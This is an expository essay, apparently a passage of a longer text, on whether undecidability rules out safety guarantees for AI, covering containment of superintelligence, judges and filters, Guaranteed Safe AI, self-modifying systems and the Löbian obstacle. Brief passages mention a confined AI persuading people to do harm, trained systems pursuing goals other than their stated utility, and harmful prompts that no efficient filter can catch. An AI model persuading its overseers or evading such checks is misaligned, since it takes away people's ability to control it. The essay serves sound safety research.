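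A screen may not be harmless either, since its text could persuade someone to do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues mention an experiment on this danger by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a suggestion by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that a confined AI should answer only yes or no. Persuasion is a serious problem for containment, but it comes from human psychology and would remain even if halting were decidable.

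The paper's definition of control also requires more than safety, since control must allow every harmless run as well as block every harmful one. The theorem does not rule out a stricter procedure that blocks every harmful run and some harmless ones. A run-time monitor even handles HaltHarm without mistakes. It lets T run and stops the program just before the harmful operation, so it never has to predict whether T will halt.

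Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the reply that we could use only programs we can verify. They answer that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, as in train scheduling. They think a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input, and that it would need all this to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. The point about the language is weak, because a proof covers one program, not everything its language can express. The point about usefulness is better, because a machine limited to a short list of approved actions may be no help in an epidemic. But how much freedom such work requires is a question about epidemics and engineering that computability theory can't settle.

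They also compare the task with identifying busy beavers. They suggest that if we struggle to judge machines with five states, a superintelligence with arbitrarily many must be even harder to judge. About 40 five-state machines were unresolved when they wrote, but the 2024 Coq proof settled them all. More importantly, size is a poor guide to difficulty. Nobody knows whether the six-state machine Antihydra halts, but the seL4 team could prove that every call to its far larger kernel finishes because the team designed the kernel with that proof in mind.

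"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" allows for approximate solutions and says that the best we can hope for is an arbitrarily small but positive rate of error. Undecidability does not imply this, because a sound checker that may answer "don't know" never gives a wrong verdict. The paper acknowledges that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident in practice that these will not start a nuclear war. It accepts that computability theory can't determine whether anyone could be as confident about a superintelligence.

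### Two kinds of worst case

Großmann argues more broadly that alignment is not solvable, because AI systems are difficult to verify, monitor and train. He accepts that the theorems on verification are about worst cases, but argues that a general guarantee should be judged by worst cases because it has to hold in rare and difficult situations as well as typical ones.

The hardness theorems are about the worst system that a verifier could be given. A developer who wants to guarantee one system only has to cover the worst input that system could receive. The network verifier α,β-CROWN does this when it proves that a classifier gives the right answer for every input in a region, even though the general problem is NP-complete.

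The same distinction applies to a result by Ball and colleagues that Großmann cites. They construct language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. This is a good reason not to assume that an efficient filter can protect a powerful model, but it does not establish that the models people use have this weakness.

The worst system matters more to a regulator who must judge whatever companies submit. Even then, the regulator can refuse to license any system that its maker hasn't shown to be safe. Undecidability means the regulator can't avoid refusing some safe systems this way, but it never forces the regulator to approve an unsafe one.

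### Does finiteness help?

Real machines have finite memory, so whether they halt is decidable in principle. Sceptics can respond with a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. It states that no program can confirm every statement of first-order logic that is true in all finite structures.

The proof is another reduction. Given a machine M, we can write a statement that is true in a finite structure exactly when that structure encodes a complete run of M, from start to halt. M therefore runs forever exactly when the negation of the statement is true in every finite structure. A program that could confirm every such negation could also confirm, for every machine that runs forever, that it never halts, and no program can do that.

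So even if every computer is finite, no method can confirm every true claim of the form "this holds on finite hardware of any size". But a particular computer is a single finite structure, so we can decide any first-order claim about it by exhaustive checking, although this may take far too long. We can also prove some claims for all sizes at once, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem only limits methods that must handle every statement, just as the halting theorem only limits methods that must handle every program. For example, we proved earlier that a program which keeps adding 2 to 0 never reaches 7, and that proof works for wrap-around variables with any number of bits.

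### Building safe systems instead of checking arbitrary ones

If the difficulty is verifying arbitrary systems, we can try to build systems that are easier to verify. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose starting with a finite set of models proved to be aligned and a finite set of operations proved to preserve alignment. Any system built from these in finitely many steps is then also aligned, which gives infinitely many aligned systems without anyone having to check each one.

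To say what "aligned" means, they assume a judge, a program J that takes an input i and an output o and accepts or rejects the output. If a model M always halts, we can wrap it in a filter:

```
o = M(i)
if J(i, o) accepts, return o
otherwise, return an output that J is known to accept
```

The filtered system satisfies J on every input, and the proof does not depend on how M works, so M could be a huge neural network that nobody understands. For example, a classifier that should output a probability might sometimes return 1.3. A final step that replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0 guarantees an output in the right range, but that output may still be wrong.

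The filter requires an acceptable fallback for every input. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car at high speed may have no action that is sure to be safe. J must also always halt. If the output is a program, J can't decide in general whether running it would delete a file, so J has to apply a stricter rule that rejects some harmless programs.

Combining safe components can also produce an unsafe system. Suppose one component reads a private file and passes the text on, and another posts whatever it receives on a public website. Each may be harmless by itself, but together they publish the file. Components that each halt will still halt when run one after another, but confidentiality can be lost, so designers must prove separately which operations preserve the property they want. Großmann sees the same problem in groups of AI agents. He cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues of models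 trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. Organisations of several such agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents, but their solutions scored worse on ethical criteria.

### Halting is not enough

Melo and colleagues also argue that an AI system should always halt, because its other properties then become decidable. This is true if its inputs also have a fixed length. A system that takes L bits has 2^L possible inputs. If it halts on all of them, we can in principle run it on each one and apply the judge to every output. The claim is false for inputs of unlimited length, because Rice's limit also holds for programs that always halt.

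The claim also fails for a system that answers an endless series of requests. For example, a robot could handle request number n by running M on w for n steps and deleting a file if M has halted by then. Like the program we considered with Rice's theorem, it finishes every request in finite time, but no checker can decide, for every M and w, whether it will ever delete the file. The computer scientists Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann have studied the verification of robots that, like this one, always respond in finite time.

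Melo and colleagues recognise the problem for agents that call a language model in a loop. They suggest limiting the whole process with a global counter, or with a hidden parameter that eventually drives the model into a final state it cannot leave. They want few enough final states, perhaps 32, for human specialists to examine each one. They also suggest keeping the number of steps to about 2^80 rather than 2^1,000,000. A computer taking 10^18 steps per second would need two weeks for 2^80 steps, so even this limit would permit only a few complete simulations.

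Another of their suggestions is to make continued operation unattractive to the system. It would maximise

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with the running time t until it exceeds every possible reward. Suppose no reward is above 1,000 and the cost after t hours is e^t. After about 6.9 hours, U is negative in every state, and the system would do better to have stopped earlier. But this gives a guarantee only if the system really does maximise U. A trained system may have learned to pursue something else, which is the very problem that Melo and colleagues set out to solve. A counter outside the system's control doesn't depend on what the system pursues.

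They acknowledge that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. For example, a system certain to stop after an hour can still do harm in the first minute. They also acknowledge that their article restates known theorems and reports no experiments.

### Guarantees about a model of the world

Other proposals aim at guarantees for much more capable systems. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work. Melo and colleagues describe Tegmark and Omohundro's plan as building AI from components with proven safety properties, supported by provable contracts and compliant hardware.

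Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. Undecidability does not rule out such a guarantee in principle, because the verifier can reject any system it cannot prove safe, even if some of those systems are safe.

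Großmann's objection is that such a guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model, and that an accurate model of an open, changing environment is a lot to assume. We can put this in numbers. If the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most ε when the model is right, then the overall probability of harm is at most

ε + (probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters).

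If ε is one in a million but the model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of omitting something important, the sum is about one in a hundred, and a better proof would hardly reduce it.

One of his examples shows how a model can miss something through no fault of its designers. An AI helps a pharmaceutical company optimise how a protein binds, and the work is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later, a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related binding interaction, and the same knowledge becomes dangerous. No analysis of the AI's code could have revealed this, because the danger depended on a fact about the pathogen.

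Specifying what counts as safe is at least as difficult as verifying it. Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that someone has written perfectly reliable rules against harm in a precise programming language. Großmann doubts that anyone could, because people disagree about what they value, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of it, and their values change, partly under the influence of AI itself. On this view, even a perfect verifier would lack a suitable specification to check a system against.

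Supporters of formal methods can answer that many useful requirements are much narrower than "never harm anyone". For example, a robot arm must stay inside its cage, or an agent must not spend more than $100 without confirmation or connect to any computer outside an approved list. Großmann accepts that a target of this kind, such as a list of approved actions, can be explicit. Designers can also account for some of what they don't know about the world by using a cautious model that allows for many possible events, as Akintunde and colleagues do for their agents. Allowing for more events makes the model more likely to include what really happens, but fewer systems will pass.

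A collection of narrow requirements may still leave out important harms. In Großmann's example, a company forbids its AI to attack software and asks it to write a secure chat program. The AI notices an unknown flaw in a widely used cryptographic library and uses an odd workaround to avoid the faulty function. It has attacked nothing, but anyone who reads the code may guess where the flaw is. This resembles the confidentiality requirement we considered earlier. To find out whether the program reveals the flaw, we would have to compare it with what the AI would have written if the flaw had not existed, and checking a rule about permitted actions does not involve that comparison.

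### Systems that change themselves

So far, the system under examination has stayed the same. If it can rewrite its own code, a proof about today's version may say nothing about tomorrow's. The halting problem returns in an obvious way:

```
version 1: install version 2
version 2: run M on w, then delete the file
```

Version 1 deletes nothing itself, but its successor is safe only if M never halts on w. So no checker can decide, for every safe program, whether its next version will be safe. This is Rice's theorem again, applied to a program's successor instead of its own behavior.

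A system that keeps changing can still have a lasting certificate, although some sceptics draw the stronger conclusion that it can't. For example, a chess program might rewrite its method of choosing moves after every game, while a fixed outer part gives the method one minute per move and replaces any missing or illegal move with a legal one. If the method can't alter the outer part, the program will always make legal moves. The proof covers every future version because it doesn't depend on how the method works.

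A more general design lets the system propose any successor, provided a proof comes with it:

```
whenever the system proposes a successor and a proof:
    if the checker accepts the proof, install the successor
    otherwise, keep the current version
```

The proof must establish that the successor never deletes the file and never interferes with the checker. The invariant is that the installed version has passed this check. If the checker is sound and the first version passes, no version will ever delete the file, even if the series of versions never ends. However, the system will reject some safe improvements because it cannot find proofs for them. It must also wait for the check to finish before it runs a successor, because the successor's behaviour is not guaranteed until then.

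Yampolskiy and others have stressed that every verifier may itself be wrong, which leads to an endless regress of verifiers. The worry is greatest if each overseer must be at least as capable as the system it oversees, since it would then be just as hard to verify. An overseer that only watches behaviour may well need to be that capable, but a proof checker does not, because checking a proof is far easier than finding it. Coq could verify the proof of S(5) without any of the ingenuity needed to find it. We still have to trust a small program and the hardware that runs it, so the regress ends in something less than certainty, as it does for all mathematics that relies on computers.

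A system that has to decide for itself whether to trust a successor faces a subtler difficulty. Suppose it reasons in a formal theory T and wants a successor that also uses T and acts only when T proves the action safe. To approve the successor in general, it would have to prove in T that whatever T proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's second theorem, prevents this. It states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. The system can therefore prove that a particular conclusion of its successor is reliable only if T already proves that conclusion. It could choose a successor with a weaker theory that T can prove reliable, but that successor would need a weaker one still, and a system that starts ten levels up could approve only ten generations this way. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. The design with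 a fixed checker avoids it because people assume from outside that the checker is sound, so the system never has to prove it.

### Accurate, trusted and as good as a human

That difference between what a system can prove and what people who trust it can prove is the subject of Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. They define three properties:

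- a system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know";
- it is trusted by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate;
- it reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. In the simplest case, the system A judges whether programs always stop, and A itself always stops. The proof uses a program much like the one we built against sound checkers in the first section. This program runs A on the program's own code, loops forever if A answers "always stops", and stops otherwise. If A is accurate, it never gives that answer, so the program stops. People who assume that A is accurate can work out that the program always stops, but A can't output that answer.

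Panigrahy and Sharan add the role of trust. The human proof is short only because it assumes that A is accurate. If A is inaccurate, the program may loop forever while everyone who trusts A has a "proof" that it stops. Giving A the same premise about itself would produce a new system, and a new program could be built to defeat that system.

The result can be extended in several ways. For any time limit T, there is a program that does not halt within T steps. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, but A must answer "don't know" if it runs for less than about T steps. A similar theorem covers whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided A always stops and never enters such a state itself. In another extension, A may give probabilities that are off by as much as 0.25, but it still always abstains on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

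These results depend on a strict definition of human-level reasoning. A system that solved every other problem better than any person would still not meet the definition if it failed on one program built around the system itself. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that their results are worst-case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also distinguish their claim from the controversial arguments of John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human minds surpass all machines.

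*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, used "safety" for what the later version calls accuracy, and "AGI" for human-level reasoning. The new names are better because a system that never makes a false claim may still do harm, and refusing to answer questions about itself doesn't necessarily make a system harmful. An accurate and trusted checker that sometimes abstains is a sound verification tool, which is good news for anyone who wants guarantees.

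### What the two sides disagree about

Whether undecidability rules out a safety guarantee depends largely on which systems need one. The sceptics are right that no perfect method exists for judging every system anyone might build, but the theorems don't prevent developers from choosing to build a system they can verify. Most developers of large models currently train a system first and then try to find out what it has learned, so their position is closer to the one the sceptics describe. Melo and colleagues want to prove properties of an architecture before training it. They note that current methods, such as training on human preferences or filtering outputs with learned classifiers, resemble their judge but lack a proof. They leave applying their approach to language models for future work.

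The sides also mean different things by a guarantee. Alfonseca and colleagues write about ensuring zero risk of catastrophe, while Dalrymple and colleagues propose a bound on the risk, given a stated model of the world. No physical object can be guaranteed to carry zero risk, even if it contains no computer. Engineers give the second kind of guarantee for bridges, and their calculations assume that the steel is as strong as its supplier claims. The more practical disagreement is over whether assumptions about an AI system can be as reliable as those about steel. Großmann thinks they can't, because AI systems change the societies in which they operate. He would put more effort into monitoring their effects and making institutions resilient.

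The hardest disagreement to resolve is whether a system restricted enough to verify would still be useful. A system that can act only through a small, well-understood set of operations is much easier to verify than one that can write and run its own programs on the open internet. Sceptics expect the restricted system to be too weak for the work people want from advanced AI, or to lose out to unrestricted competitors. Supporters of provable safety expect that a powerful system could do most of its thinking without restriction, as the chess program does, and submit only its actions to a check. The theorems are compatible with both expectations. To find out who is right, somebody would have to build such a system and compare its abilities with those of unrestricted systems.
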